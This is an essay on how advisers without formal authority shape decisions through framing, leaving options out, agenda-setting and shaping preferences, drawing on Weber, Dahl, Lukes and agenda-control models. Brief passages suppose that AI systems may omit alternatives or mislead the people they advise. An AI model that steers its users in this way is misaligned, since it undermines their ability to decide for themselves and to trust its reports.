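# The power of advisers who do not decide: setting the options and shaping what decision-makers want

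## Advice, influence and formal authority

Many decisions formally belong to people who could not make them without help. A patient consents to an operation that a surgeon has proposed, an investor buys a fund that a broker picked out, and a government minister signs a document that civil servants drafted. These advisers have no right to decide, but they usually know far more about the matter than the person who does, and much of what that person believes about it comes from them. Sociologists, political scientists and economists have asked for more than a century how much control this gives advisers. The question now extends to AI systems, which people consult about their health, money and work.

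### Terms

The principal is the person or body that formally decides, such as a patient, client, minister or board of directors. An adviser is a person, organisation or AI system that recommends or informs but has no right to decide. Formal authority is the recognised right to make the decision. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) traced that right, in modern states, to rules. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser, 2021) summarises his view that people under "legal rule" obey because they believe that the rules are lawful and that the people appointed under them may give directions. Real authority, which is effective control over the outcome, may lie with someone other than the holder of formal authority.

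An adviser differs from a delegate, to whom the principal has handed the decision itself, but in practice one person may be both in the same week. Douglas Wass, for years the senior official at the British Treasury, described doing both jobs in a BBC lecture, *The Privileged Adviser* (Wass, 1983). When he represented the government at the 1976 meeting of the International Monetary Fund in Manila, he took "a number of quite political decisions" himself and tried to say what the Chancellor, Denis Healey, would have said. He was a delegate there, but an adviser when he wrote papers in London for Healey to accept or reject.

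An adviser has influence over a decision if the principal would have decided differently without the advice. Influence is difficult to measure because no one can observe the decision she would have made without the advice. The most widely cited definition of power adds intention. The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote in 1957 that one person has power over another to the extent that the first can get the second to do something she otherwise would not do, and Baldwin, in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, argues that the word "get" implies intention. A weather forecaster who reports a storm changes whether a captain sails. Most people would call this influence if the forecaster does not care whether the ship leaves port, but they might call it power if he owns a rival ship and wants to keep the captain in port.

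### A minister and her officials

Suppose a minister must decide how much to spend on road maintenance next year. Only she has the authority to sign the decision, but her officials write every paper she reads, and they may prefer a different level of spending than she does.

The officials can affect the minister's decision in several ways that ordinary language does not clearly distinguish. They inform her when they give her a true and relevant fact that she lacked, such as the condition of the bridges. They frame the choice when they describe the same options in a way that changes which one she picks. For example, one draft might describe holding the budget at last year's figure as "no increase" and another as "a cut after inflation". Both descriptions are accurate, and a minister who read both drafts would learn nothing new from the second, but if she read only one, her decision might well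 depend on which it was.

Leaving things out is the least visible of these. No paper can contain everything, so officials have to select, and the principal would never miss most of what they drop. But they may also drop an inconvenient fact or a whole alternative, such as a cheaper way of resurfacing or a spending level below last year's. The alternatives that reach her make up the option set. Officials can also select earlier, by deciding which questions deserve a paper at all. Influence over which questions and options reach the principal is called agenda-setting.

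Persuading is open argument. The officials recommend a level and give reasons, and she can see that they are doing so and reject the reasons if she finds them weak. Wass thought this was part of the job. He said a good official does not normally treat one apparently perverse decision as the minister's final word and will try to change his mind, but must accept the verdict if that fails. Deceiving means causing her to believe something that the officials themselves believe is false. They can do this with a false statement, or just as well with true statements chosen because together they mislead, in which case leaving things out becomes deception.

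These acts leave different traces. A historian who finds the paper in an archive can read its facts and arguments, and can perhaps spot a slanted phrase, but cannot see what the officials removed unless an earlier draft survives or someone talks. Anyone who judges how much advisers matter from the documents that principals saw will therefore tend to notice persuasion and miss selection.

The officials might have power over the minister in three ways. They might win an open disagreement, in which she wants one level, they press for another, and she signs theirs. They might control her options, offering her only levels that suit them and leaving out the one she would have picked. Or they might shape what she wants, so that after a year of reading their papers she sincerely prefers the level they preferred from the start. Political scientists usually associate these ideas with Dahl, with Peter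 Bachrach and Morton Baratz, and with Steven Lukes respectively, although Baldwin thinks the standard account is unfair to Dahl.

### Weber on officials and their political masters

Weber gave the classic description of the minister's position in his chapter on bureaucracy in *Economy and Society*. He wrote that the political master, who lacks training in the subject, is always in the position of "a dilettante facing the expert" when he deals with the trained official. He held that the power of a fully developed bureaucracy is always great and under normal conditions "overtowering". *Theoretical Genealogies*, part of an anthology on the state, reprints an abridged version of the chapter from Guenther Roth and Claus Wittich's 1968 English edition.

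Weber thought that the gap in knowledge between rulers and their officials was much the same under any form of government. The ruler could be a people with referendums and the right to remove officials, a parliament that can vote a government out, an aristocratic council, an elected president or a hereditary monarch. An absolute monarch looks the strongest but is in one sense the weakest, because he depends on his officials alone for information. A constitutional king with the support of part of the public can often control the experts better, since critics outside the administration can at least partly see what it is doing.

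Weber argued that bureaucracies also try to increase their advantage by keeping their knowledge and intentions secret. He granted that diplomacy and defence need some secrecy, as do firms facing competitors, but he thought officials kept secrets far beyond such cases, and he called the "office secret" the specific invention of bureaucracy. In his account, officials resist when a parliament tries to gather expert knowledge for itself, for example through a right of investigation. They prefer "a poorly informed, and hence powerless, parliament", at least as long as its ignorance does not damage their own interests. Officials thus maintain part of the knowledge gap, but part of it would remain even if they hid nothing, because they have trained for the work and do it full time.

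In Weber's main historical illustration, Frederick the Great of Prussia issued angry decrees abolishing serfdom, and his officials ignored them as the passing ideas of a dilettante. The story shows that a ruler's signature may achieve very little, but it shows less about advice, because the officials were failing to carry out a decision the king had already made. An official can defeat a minister by writing a one-sided paper before she decides or by stalling afterwards, and the two call for different remedies.

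Weber set several limits to his own claim. He denied that being indispensable is enough to give a group power, since slaves had no power even where they did nearly all the work. He left open whether officials were gaining power in the states where their numbers were growing. He noted that a monarch can always find ambitious juniors to replace an awkward official, so only officials with independent means can safely risk their posts. He also thought one group, private business, knew more about its own field than the bureaucracy did. An error in official statistics does no direct harm to the official responsible, while a miscalculation can destroy a firm.

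Weber described how rulers defended themselves as well, by setting up standing councils of experts. The responsible specialist presented a formal position paper, other members gave reasoned votes, and the ruler then confirmed or rejected the result. This slow and cumbersome procedure was meant to let the ruler use expert knowledge without surrendering to it, by keeping "one expert in check by others". In Weber's account, the councils gave way once governments wanted speed and a united front, and above all once parliaments and public criticism had grown. *Politicians and Bureaucrats in Executive Government* (2020) points out that Weber thought politicians were needed to curb a permanent administration that could become too powerful, although readers often mistake him for an advocate of bureaucracy.

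Weber's remark about the dilettante reads like a general statement of fact, but it is better taken as a hypothesis about what happens when one side has the training and the files and the other has the authority to sign. He supports it with reasoning and a few episodes, many of them Prussian. Sager and Rosser date the long chapter on bureaucracy to between 1910 and 1914 and describe it as unfinished and unrevised; his widow, Marianne Weber, published it after his death. They also stress that his model of bureaucracy is an "ideal type", a deliberately one-sided construct to compare real cases with, and that he did not mean it as a description or a recommendation.

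### The same gap in a modern ministry

According to Wass, the British central government employed over 600,000 people in 1983. About 100 ministers and politically appointed special advisers were at the top, and beneath them some 3,000 senior officials worked on public policy, roughly thirty for each political appointee. The officials' work included "identifying initiatives to be examined and followed", which is a form of agenda-setting.

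The official doctrine is that ministers choose the objectives and officials find the means, but Wass thought the line often blurred. Ministers do not always define their objectives, or they define them so loosely that someone else has to interpret them. Methods can also be as political as objectives. For example, the way officials administer a tax can affect how the public sees the government. Officials who have worked on a problem for a long time also tend to conclude that one policy is right. Lord Bridges, an earlier head of the Treasury, called an opinion of this kind, shared by officials throughout a department, the "departmental view". Such a view can influence every paper that reaches the minister, even if no official is pursuing an interest of his own.

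Richard Crossman, a Labour cabinet minister in the 1960s, suspected in his diaries that officials across Whitehall settled a common position among themselves, and that each department then presented it to its own minister as if it had been devised to further his interests. If Crossman was right, the council of rival experts that Weber described would not protect ministers, because the experts would have agreed before the meeting began. A leak in early 1979 seemed to support his suspicion. Wass had written to Peter Carey, his counterpart at the Department of Industry, about the need "to secure a higher rejection rate" for firms applying for government aid, without first consulting his own minister.

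Wass gave a more ordinary explanation. He said he had never expected Carey to give up any part of his minister's position, and Carey did not. The letter was meant to find out what opposition to expect from colleagues, so that Wass could tell his own minister when he put the issue to him. On the general question, Wass mostly accepted the doctrine that the official is the minister's servant, calling the theorist who holds it "by far the closer to the truth", though not wholly right. Neither man was a neutral witness, since Wass was defending his own profession and Crossman was complaining about his rivals in it. The letter fits both accounts, and a reader cannot choose between them without knowing what the minister would have done had nobody written it.

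The gap in knowledge between ministers and officials may also have narrowed since Weber's day because officials know less. According to a passage in *The Westminster Model Academic Commentary*, British officials once gave departments continuity, but now move on at least as fast as their ministers and are at least as likely to lack a firm grasp of their subject. The House of Commons committee PACAC found in *The Minister and the Official* (2018) that induction may introduce new ministers effectively to the pressing policy issues, but that they get little preparation for leading a department. The committee added that the first period after a minister or top official takes up post tends to determine how their relationship develops. Newcomers also form their sense of which issues are pressing during the same period.

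### Doctors, financial advisers and AI systems

The minister's position is much like that of other people who rely on expert advice. A patient relies on someone who has seen hundreds of similar cases when deciding whether to have an operation, and a saver relies on someone who reads fund documents for a living when deciding where to put a pension. In each case the decision-maker depends on the adviser because the adviser knows more, and for the same reason cannot easily tell good advice from bad.

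Results often do not show whether advice was good. A patient who recovers after surgery does not know whether she would have recovered without it. A saver whose fund has fallen cannot easily tell whether the cause was a poor recommendation or a poor year, and the minister cannot run the same year again at a different level of spending. Weber's remark about business suggests one solution, since people whose livelihood depends on getting the facts right tend to learn them. But a merchant can learn from thousands of similar decisions, while most patients have a given operation only once.

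AI systems fit the same description. Someone who asks a chatbot to summarise a long report and recommend a course of action can check the summary only by reading the report, which is the work she wanted to avoid. The system has also been trained on far more text than she could read in a lifetime. It can do most of what the minister's officials do with a paper, including supplying facts, choosing how to word them, omitting an alternative and arguing for a conclusion. Whether it can deceive in the full sense depends on whether it can be said to believe anything, which philosophers dispute, but a false summary misleads its reader either way.

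An adviser's greater knowledge does the principal no harm if he wants exactly what she wants, so his motives matter a good deal. A doctor paid for each procedure or a broker on commission earns more when the client says yes. An official normally earns the same whatever the minister decides, and his leanings are more likely to come from his department or his own idea of the public good. An AI system has no salary, but the company that built it may profit from what it recommends, and training may give it leanings that nobody at the company intended.

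The cases also differ in how easily a principal can get a second opinion. A patient can see another doctor, who may have trained elsewhere and doesn't profit from the first doctor's fee. A minister can ask a rival department or an outside economist. Someone who asks an AI system the same question twice, or asks two products that run on the same model, may get two answers that are worded differently but leave out exactly the same things.

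## Whether someone who never decides can hold power

The officials who write a minister's papers might win an argument with her, control which options she sees, or shape what she wants. The theory behind these three possibilities comes from a dispute about who ran American towns. In 1953 the sociologist Floyd Hunter described a city, which he called Regional City, where a small group of leaders controlled policy and most residents had no say. Three years later C. Wright Mills made a similar claim about the whole country in *The Power Elite*. Robert Dahl objected that neither man had examined a series of actual decisions, and a long argument followed about what would count as evidence of power. Lukes's *Power* (2005) sets out the competing views. It reprints his 1974 essay and adds later chapters in which he corrects it.

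The people in this debate wrote mostly about elites and the citizens beneath them. A minister is in a stronger position than those citizens, since she can overrule the advisers who might have power over her. The three views of power still apply to her, because none of them requires the powerful person to have a right to decide.

### Winning an open disagreement

Dahl wanted claims about power that evidence could refute. He wrote in 1958 that anyone who claims a ruling elite exists must define its members, examine a fair sample of important decisions on which the elite's preferences conflict with other people's, and find that the elite regularly gets its way. In *Who Governs?* (1961) he applied a similar method to New Haven, Connecticut, in the 1950s. For decisions on urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, he recorded each person's successes (initiating a proposal that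 won or vetoing someone else's) and defeats (putting forward a proposal that failed), and treated the people with the largest share of successes as the most influential. Different people did well in different fields, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. His ally Nelson Polsby argued that direct conflict is the closest thing to an experiment on people's capacity to affect outcomes.

For an adviser, this gives the disagreement test, which is whether the adviser prevails when they and the principal openly disagree. A researcher would collect the cases where the minister wanted one level of road spending and her officials pressed for another, and count how often she signed off on their figure. A follower of Dahl would credit the officials with a good deal of influence over roads if she gave way in thirty cases out of forty, even though none of them has the right to sign, and with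 very little if she gave way in only two.

Counting how often someone gets their way can mislead in both directions, because people choose their disagreements. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, gave the example of an American president who sends Congress only bills that a majority will probably like. Congress passes them all, but that gives him no power over it. They took the point from the political scientist Carl Friedrich, who called it the "rule of anticipated reactions". Officials who have learned what their minister will accept can build up a similarly perfect record. They can also look weaker than they are if they give way on the wording of every speech and fight only over the budget. Bachrach and Baratz wanted researchers to record not just the number of wins but also the range of issues on which someone prevails, how many people each issue affects, and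 how much it matters to them.

An adviser may also win an argument because the argument is good. If the officials show the minister that three bridges will close without more money and she changes her mind, Lukes was inclined to say both that they have exercised power over her and that they have not. They caused her to do something she would not otherwise have done, but she accepted their reasons for herself, so the change seems due to the reasons rather than the officials. He saw no way to resolve this. The disagreement test therefore measures how often an adviser changes a principal's mind, but someone must still look at the arguments to find out whether the principal was right to change it.

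The test also does not cover the many papers on which minister and officials never disagree. Dahl was partly aware of this gap, which supports Baldwin's complaint that the standard account is unfair to Dahl. In one passage of *Who Governs?* he counted initiating a policy that meets no opposition as a sign of influence. Lukes praised the insight but argued that Dahl's method could not make use of it because it depends on conflict.

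### Leaving options out

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued in 1962 that power has a second "face" that Dahl's method cannot detect. Someone can exercise power by confining decisions to safe issues. They held that a person or group has power to the extent that it creates or reinforces barriers to the public airing of conflicts, consciously or not. They built on the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's phrase "organization is the mobilization of bias", which means that any way of organising politics lets some conflicts in and keeps others out.

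Bachrach and Baratz's article of the following year defines power in a way that would exclude most advisers. On their account, one party has power over another only if their values conflict, the second complies, and he does so because he fears the first will take away something he values more than what he would gain by refusing. Their example is a sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a trained soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the sentry has not exercised power, even though he has a gun. A minister's officials can threaten her with little more than delay or a resignation that would embarrass her, so by this definition they seldom have power over her.

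Instead, the officials have influence or authority over her, or they manipulate her. They have influence, in the article's sense, if she changes course without any threat, perhaps out of respect for them. They have authority if she accepts a recommendation because she believes someone could defend it with reasons that make sense by her own values. This is not the same as formal authority. Nobody has to state the reasons, and much expert advice works this way, since a minister who accepts that a bridge needs replacing rarely asks for the stress calculations. If the reasons do not exist, the authority is "false". The officials manipulate her if she complies without recognising that anyone wants something from her.

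Lukes noticed that Bachrach and Baratz used "power" in two senses, a narrow one for control that rests on threats and a broad one for every form of successful control. He suggested calling the narrow kind "coercion". The broad sense is the useful one here, because an adviser who never threatens anyone may still control what happens.

Bachrach and Baratz later defined a nondecision, in their book *Power and Poverty* (1970), as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the interests of the person who makes it. People can stifle a demand before anyone voices it, keep it hidden, kill it before it reaches those who decide, or wreck it when it is carried out. Frederick the Great's officials wrecked his decrees against serfdom at that last stage. Officials who drop a cheap method of resurfacing from the minister's paper kill the proposal before it reaches her.

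Nondecisions can also silence advisers. Bachrach and Baratz took an example from a study of a small American town, called Springdale in the book. The school administrators there had real grievances but kept quiet, without anyone having to block them, because they knew that the town held to rural values, settled every issue by unanimous vote, and had few professionals in leading positions. A minister may likewise shape the agenda without knowing it, if her officials stop writing papers about a subject she is known to dislike.

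Bachrach and Baratz's idea has to be adjusted to fit advice. They looked for someone outside the process with a grievance, and said that where no one has even a hidden grievance, researchers must presume that people agree. But when officials leave out a cheaper method, the person who loses by it may be the minister herself, and she has no grievance about a method she has never heard of. The option test avoids this problem because it depends on whether the principal's choice changes when someone else draws up the options. If a rival department writes the road paper, includes the cheaper method, and she picks it, then her own officials had been controlling the outcome, whether or not anyone had complained.

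### How to study something that did not happen

Polsby thought studying nondecisions was unworkable because, for every event, infinitely many other things could have happened, and it was unclear who should decide which of them mattered. He accepted that researchers could study outcomes that many people in a community wanted and did not get, but he objected to outsiders picking non-events that the residents themselves did not care about. Raymond Wolfinger added that there are so many possible nondecisions that every observer can find ones that suit his politics. He also pointed out that when people do not behave as a theory of their interests predicts, either someone has exercised power over them or the theory is wrong, and the method cannot show which.

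Bachrach and Baratz conceded that no one can see a nondecision, but replied that an investigator can see the suppressed issue and the rules and habits that work against it. Matthew Crenson gave a more convincing answer in *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) by comparing places. Gary and East Chicago are neighbouring cities in Indiana that had similar populations and equally dirty air. East Chicago passed a law to clean its air in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. A single company, US Steel, had built and dominated Gary, which also had a strong party organisation. In 1949 East Chicago had several steel companies and no strong party organisation.

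Crenson argued that US Steel kept air pollution off the political agenda largely by doing nothing. People expected the company to object, so they did not raise the issue. When activists raised it, executives agreed that pollution was terrible and then took no position. One activist recalled, "If only there had been a fight, then something might have been accomplished!" Crenson also analysed interviews with political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended not to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

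The comparison answers Polsby's objection about an infinity of non-events, because what failed to happen in Gary did happen next door. It is a weaker answer to Wolfinger's dilemma. The two cities differed in both their companies and their party organisation, so comparing them cannot separate the two causes. The survey of 51 cities shows that industry's reputation was associated with silence, but not that one produced the other. Gary's residents may also have thought that clean air would mean losing jobs, as the political scientist Keith Dowding has suggested, in which case some of their silence was a choice between two things they wanted. Lukes, who admired the study, accepted its conclusion on the assumption that pollution control did not have to mean unemployment.

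Omissions from a minister's paper are easier to study than omissions from a city's politics, because the question is narrower and other people have often answered it. If a neighbouring country's roads department considered the cheap method last year, its absence from this paper needs explaining. The same is true if an earlier draft included it. But the comparison is weaker when conditions differ, since a country with milder winters may have good reasons to consider a method that would fail here.

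The political scientist Geoffrey Debnam argued in 1975 that the concept of nondecisions confuses covert control with general bias. Officials may cut the cheap method because it would shrink their department's budget, or because road papers have always offered three levels of spending and the form has no space for a new method. Either way, the minister loses the option, but only in the first case has anyone set out to keep it from her.

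In *Power and Poverty*, Bachrach and Baratz treated this difference as secondary. They wrote that their concern was whether and how the defenders of existing arrangements exercise power and with what effects, not whether they do so consciously. This leaves open who is responsible. Lukes offers a workable standard, which is that people exercise power only if they could have acted differently and could have found out what their actions would do. A drug company that sells a dangerous product exercises power over its customers even if its scientists did not know of the danger, provided they could have checked. Cigarette makers did not exercise this kind of power before anyone suspected that smoking was harmful. By this standard, officials who have used the same form for ten years and never asked what it leaves out have exercised power over their minister. The option test will detect the effect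 of the form as well as the effect of a deliberate cut, but it cannot tell them apart.

### Shaping what the principal wants

Lukes thought Bachrach and Baratz had not gone far enough, because they still looked for conflict, at least in the form of a hidden grievance. He argued that the most effective use of power prevents conflict from arising. One person may get another to do something he does not want to do, but may also influence or determine what the other wants. In his 1974 essay, Lukes defined exercising power as affecting someone in a way contrary to that person's interests, and allowed that the person might be unaware of those interests.

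The view implies that the minister's officials might have had the most power over her in a year when she and they never disagreed. But she might equally have agreed with them because they were right, or because she already held the same opinions when she arrived. To tell these cases apart, a researcher needs to know what she would have wanted without her officials' help.

Polsby had already attacked the idea that an analyst can assign people "real" interests. An analyst who does so can accuse people of "false class consciousness" whenever they disagree with him, and no evidence could refute him. This is a serious worry about advice too, because an adviser can do the same to a principal. For example, a doctor who is sure he knows his patient's real interests can treat her refusal as a symptom of her illness.

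Lukes answered that the person subject to power, rather than the person who holds it, identifies their own real interests, by choosing under conditions of relative autonomy and in particular independently of the power in question. He then looked for situations that come close to this, such as when control weakens, as in Czechoslovakia in 1968, or when people have an opportunity to leave. In India, many lower castes adopted the customs of Brahmins in order to rise, although the caste system in theory forbade it, and many people at the bottom converted to Islam, Christianity or Buddhism, which proclaimed equality. Outsiders had often taken the system for a case of genuine agreement on unequal values. Lukes admitted that such evidence can never be conclusive, but its existence means that the claim about real interests is open to evidence, which Polsby had denied.

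The informed-principal test is whether a principal would want the same thing if she knew as much as her adviser. A minister who spent twenty years as a highway engineer already knows what happens to a neglected road, so her preferences are some guide to what ordinary ministers would want if they knew more. Health economists have used the same idea by comparing ordinary patients with patients who are doctors.

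Lukes asked for independence from the person with power, which knowledge does not guarantee. A former engineer may have learned her engineering in the same department that now advises her. She might then want what the officials want because they trained her, and the test would not detect their influence. It works best when the informed principal acquired her knowledge elsewhere. An informed principal may also differ from an uninformed one in income or temperament, and then the two would have chosen differently even with the same knowledge.

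### The adviser who means well

Lukes later listed the mistakes in his 1974 essay. He had confused power, a capacity that someone may hold without ever using, with the exercise of power. He had written about domination as if it were the whole of power, though a person can also be powerful by serving other people's interests. He had also treated each person's interests as a single thing, though people have several interests, which often conflict. His revised definition of power is the ability to bring about significant effects, by furthering one's own interests or by affecting other people's for better or worse.

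The correction changes whether a benevolent adviser counts as having power. Suppose officials leave out the cheap resurfacing method because they know it cracks in hard frost, and the minister does not have the hour it would take to explain this. Under the 1974 essay's definition, the officials have influence but no power, because their interests do not conflict with the minister's. Under the later definition, they have power and use it in her interest. The tests support the later definition. If someone else drew up the paper and included the cheap method, she might well choose it, so the option test shows control. If she understood frost damage, she would have left it out too, so the informed-principal test shows no harm.

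The correction also shows a limit of all three tests, which detect power only when something makes the outcome differ. If officials could mislead their minister whenever they liked but always wrote honest, complete papers, none of the tests would detect that capacity. It would still exist, and different officials could use it.

In 1974 Lukes considered two answers to whether power over someone can serve her real interests. The first is that it can, but that the power ends when she recognises those interests, as the minister would accept the omission once she learned about frost. The second is that everyone has a real interest in her own autonomy, so no one can control her for her own good. He saw that the first answer could excuse tyranny and that the second turns nearly all influence into power. He was attracted to the second but adopted the first, on condition that her interests are established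 by evidence and not by the powerful person's say-so. On this view, well-meaning advisers should eventually let the principal find out what they did. The first answer probably does not cover officials who would be embarrassed if the minister discovered why they had left something out.

He also quotes the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who wrote that one person may hold another in his power by doing him a service that binds him so closely that he would "rather be guided by his benefactor's judgment than by his own". Spinoza thought this hold lasts only as long as the hope of benefit. Many clients are in this position, and a patient who trusts a family doctor may be in it for decades, with no harm done and no bad motive on either side.

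Teaching also changes what people want, but hardly anyone thinks a good teacher controls her pupils' minds. The philosopher Charles Taylor pointed out that people usually come to like what they ate as children, but that it would be absurd to say their culture dominates them for that reason. A change in someone's preferences therefore does not by itself show that anyone has interfered with that person. The political philosopher Thomas Wartenberg called teaching, parenting and therapy "transformative" uses of power because they increase the other person's ability to act.

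Teaching can be told apart from the troubling kind of preference shaping by what the principal can do afterwards. If the officials have taught the minister about roads, she can find the weak point in their next paper, but if they have only brought her round to their opinion, she agrees with the paper and could not say what would be wrong with the alternative. Another test is whether the effect would last if she learned how they produced it. A pupil who learns that her teacher chose the examples to make a point clear usually goes on believing the point, but a minister who learns that her officials showed her only photographs of the worst roads may think again.

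Officials might carefully train their minister in a method of comparing costs and benefits that puts no value on noise. The training would make her better at checking their figures, but also more likely to overlook noise, as they do. Someone who learned the subject elsewhere could notice the omission, but she probably would not.

### Agreement, selection and luck

A principal may follow an adviser's advice because the adviser changed her mind, because the two already agreed, or because she chose an adviser who agrees with her. The advice changes the decision only in the first case.

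The political theorist Brian Barry distinguished luck from decisiveness in an article on whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. Lukes and Haglund (2005) quote his definitions in *Power and Luck*. Luck is the chance that things turn out as someone wishes even if he does nothing about it, and decisiveness is how much his own efforts add to that chance. His overall success is the sum of the two. Suppose one official gets the road budget he wants 85 per cent of the time, and would get it 80 per cent of the time if he stayed silent. A second official succeeds only half the time, but would succeed 20 per cent of the time if he stayed silent. The first official's advice adds 5 percentage points to his chance of success and the second's adds 30, although the first would seem more influential to anyone who looked at how often the minister follows each of them.

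Barry defined power by the range of unfavourable preferences among other people within which someone can still be decisive, rather than by decisiveness on one occasion. Dowding similarly held the actor and his resources constant and let everyone else's preferences vary. A change of government comes close to this in practice, since the same officials face a new minister who wants different things. If road spending stays the same through several changes of minister, between parties that promised opposite policies, the officials look powerful, unless something else, such as the state of the bridges, kept it there. If spending follows each new minister, the officials who seemed influential under the last one were mostly lucky.

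Dowding went further and argued that some groups enjoy "systematic luck". Capitalists get much of what they want from governments without acting, because politicians need a growing economy to win elections. He warned against assuming that when some people lack power, others must be stopping them from getting what they want. Likewise, a minister may have few options because money is short, and her officials may like the result without having caused it.

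Lukes and Haglund objected that luck explains nothing, and that calling it systematic stretches the meaning of "luck" too far. If the same people benefit year after year, an explanation should identify what keeps the arrangement in place. They also rejected several of Dowding's assumptions about power. They argued that people can exercise power by failing to act, or without intending to, as investors do when their decisions put strangers out of work. Above all, one person's power may shape what another wants. They cited John Gaventa's study of mine-owners and miners in the Appalachians, where the owners first won open struggles and then controlled what came up for decision, until eventually the miners acquiesced.

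This last objection applies to the calculation above, because luck in Barry's sense depends on what the minister would want if the official kept silent today. If she would want it because of papers he wrote last year, the calculation counts his earlier success as luck. Measuring from an earlier starting point, such as her views before she took office, would correct this. Critics can always claim that the influence began earlier still, at her university or in the newspapers she read, but at some point they must produce evidence. Estimating an adviser's effect still requires Barry's distinction, and Lukes and Haglund show why its baseline needs checking.

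A decision-maker may also agree with an adviser because she chose one who shared her views. A minister who wants to build roads may hire a special adviser who wants the same, and keep him as long as he says so. She would follow nearly all his advice, and the record would look the same as if he controlled her decisions, even though her views had determined the advice she received. Historians face the same problem with presidents, who choose many of their own advisers. It is less serious for permanent officials, because a new minister inherits most of them.

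An adviser chosen for one opinion can still have influence on other subjects. A minister who hired him for his views on roads may have no views of her own on ferries, and he might influence her a great deal there. So a researcher who suspects that an adviser was chosen because he already agreed with the minister can study subjects that played no part in the appointment, or advisers the minister did not choose, ideally ones assigned at random.

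### The right to dismiss

Many principals can dismiss an adviser who displeases them, as when a patient changes doctors or a client leaves her broker. A natural objection to everything above is that such advisers have power only as long as the principal allows it.

The threat of dismissal limits an adviser who disagrees openly, but less than the formal right to dismiss suggests. Bachrach and Baratz argued that a threat works only if the person threatened understands what the other wants, sees the penalty as a loss, minds it more than complying, and believes that the other will carry it out. A famous general may defy the president if he thinks the president lacks the public support to remove him. Bachrach and Baratz treated carrying out a penalty as an admission of defeat. When President Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 for publicly criticizing his policy in Korea, he showed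 that he could not make the general comply. But he also got a commander who would, and Bachrach and Baratz accepted that punishing one person can make threats against others more believable.

The right to dismiss is much weaker against an adviser who controls the options or has shaped what the principal wants, because the principal must first notice that something is wrong. The minister has no reason to remove officials for leaving out a method she has never heard of, and even less reason to remove officials she has come to agree with, whom she may well promote. Fear of dismissal can even make matters worse, because it gives an official a motive to drop options that would annoy her.

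It also matters who would replace the adviser. Lukes distinguishes cases where one person's action changes the result from cases where two people each do enough to produce it. In the second kind, neither person makes a difference, because the other's action would have been enough, but both have in a sense exercised power. If every official in the roads department shares the departmental view, any of them would have written the same paper. Dismissing the author would change nothing, and a researcher who studied him alone would find no effect. The power belongs to the department, and the minister can escape it only by taking advice from outside.

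### Whether AI adds a fourth face

In *The Age of Pre-emptive Power*, Zachary Tumin and Rasmus Edelmann (2025), of Columbia University, propose an addition to the three faces of power. They argue that Dahl, Bachrach and Baratz, and Lukes all assumed that human institutions create the setting in which people decide and that this setting changes at about human speed. AI systems now sort information, forecast events and recommend responses faster than people can follow. They determine which patients look high-risk on a doctor's screen and which cases rise to the top of an investigator's list.

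Tumin and Edelmann call the resulting ability to shape other people's information, options and expectations "anticipatory influence". It becomes "pre-emptive power" when the system can also act on its forecasts, alone or in close coordination with people, and so intervene before the conditions it predicts have developed. By the time anyone visibly decides, the system has already ruled out many possible futures. They presented this idea in an issues paper for discussion. Their *AI Power at Tempo* (May 2026) restated it with more emphasis on what happens by default before anyone formally decides, and applied it to eight cases in fields from policing to software engineering.

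The examples describe something real, but most of them can be explained without a new face of power. A list that puts some cases at the top and others near the bottom is a form of agenda-setting. Bachrach and Baratz had already said that people can create barriers unconsciously, and Lukes allowed for effects that nobody intended, so neither view requires a person to deliberately keep a case off the list. The option test works well here because a hospital can have experienced nurses or a second system rank the same patients and see whether the doctors' decisions change. That is easier than asking a rival ministry to rewrite a road paper.

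The part of pre-emptive power that does go beyond the three faces of power also goes beyond advice. A trading program that moves money in milliseconds, or a car that reroutes itself, is no longer an adviser, because somebody has delegated the decision to it. Grouping such systems with advisory ones hides a difference that matters for responsibility, since a doctor who follows a ranking still decides and a passenger in a self-driving car does not. Eight cases can illustrate how pre-emptive power might work, but showing that it is a separate face would require applying the older views to the same cases and finding an effect those views don't explain.

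The speed of advice may affect whether a decision-maker can question it, a point that Tumin and Edelmann's argument only partly brings out. A minister who distrusts a paper can send it back, ask who left out the cheap method and wait a week for the answer. But a nurse whose list of patients re-sorts itself every few minutes has no time to ask why someone has dropped to the bottom, and by the next shift there may be no record that he was ever near the top.

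## Formal models of what an adviser can gain

If a minister picks a different level of road spending when a rival department draws up the options, her own officials had some control over her choice. The change does not show how much they could have gained from that control, or what would have stopped them from gaining more. Economists have worked this out for simplified cases in which an adviser and a decision-maker want different things and each acts sensibly given what the other will do. The answers are exact but hold only for people who behave as the model assumes.

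### A take-it-or-leave-it offer

In many American school districts, officials proposed a budget and residents could only vote for or against it. If they rejected it, spending went to a fallback level set by law, such as last year's figure or zero. Romer and Rosenthal modelled this kind of vote in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). They assumed officials wanted to spend more than most voters did, perhaps because a school superintendent sincerely believes in schools.

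The same reasoning applies to the minister and her road budget. Suppose she wants to spend 100 million, current spending is 40 million and her officials want 150 million. They write the only proposal, and if she refuses it, spending stays at 40. If she dislikes overspending as much as underspending by the same amount, she will accept anything from 40 to 160, so the officials propose 150 and she signs. If current spending were 80, she would accept nothing above 120, and the officials would get 120. If it were already 100, they could get no increase.

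The officials therefore gain more when current spending is further below the 100 million she would choose herself. Control of the proposal is worth 50 million to them when spending starts at 40 million, and 20 million when it starts at 80 million. They never have to argue with her or overrule her, so a researcher who counted open disagreements would find none.

Romer and Rosenthal trace this power to "barriers to entry" in drafting alternatives. If the minister could cross out 150 and write 100, the officials would gain nothing. In practice she can do this, but it takes work, because someone has to price the alternative, check that it is legal and defend it to the finance ministry. Suppose she dislikes this work as much as spending 15 million too much or too little. She will then sign anything up to 115 and draft her own option if the officials ask for more. The most they can get is 115,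 whether current spending is 40 or 80.

The cost of drafting limits the officials only when it is smaller than the harm of leaving things as they are. If current spending were 90, the minister would refuse anything above 110 and would not need her own draft. When the drafting cost does limit them, officials who know she could write her own paper will ask for only 115, so she never has to write it. Her ability to draft an option therefore saves her 35 million a year even if she never uses it, and a historian who found that she had drafted nothing in five years might wrongly conclude that it made no difference. Anything that lowers the cost of drafting helps her, such as a special adviser who can estimate what a proposal would cost or a copy of last year's rejected options.

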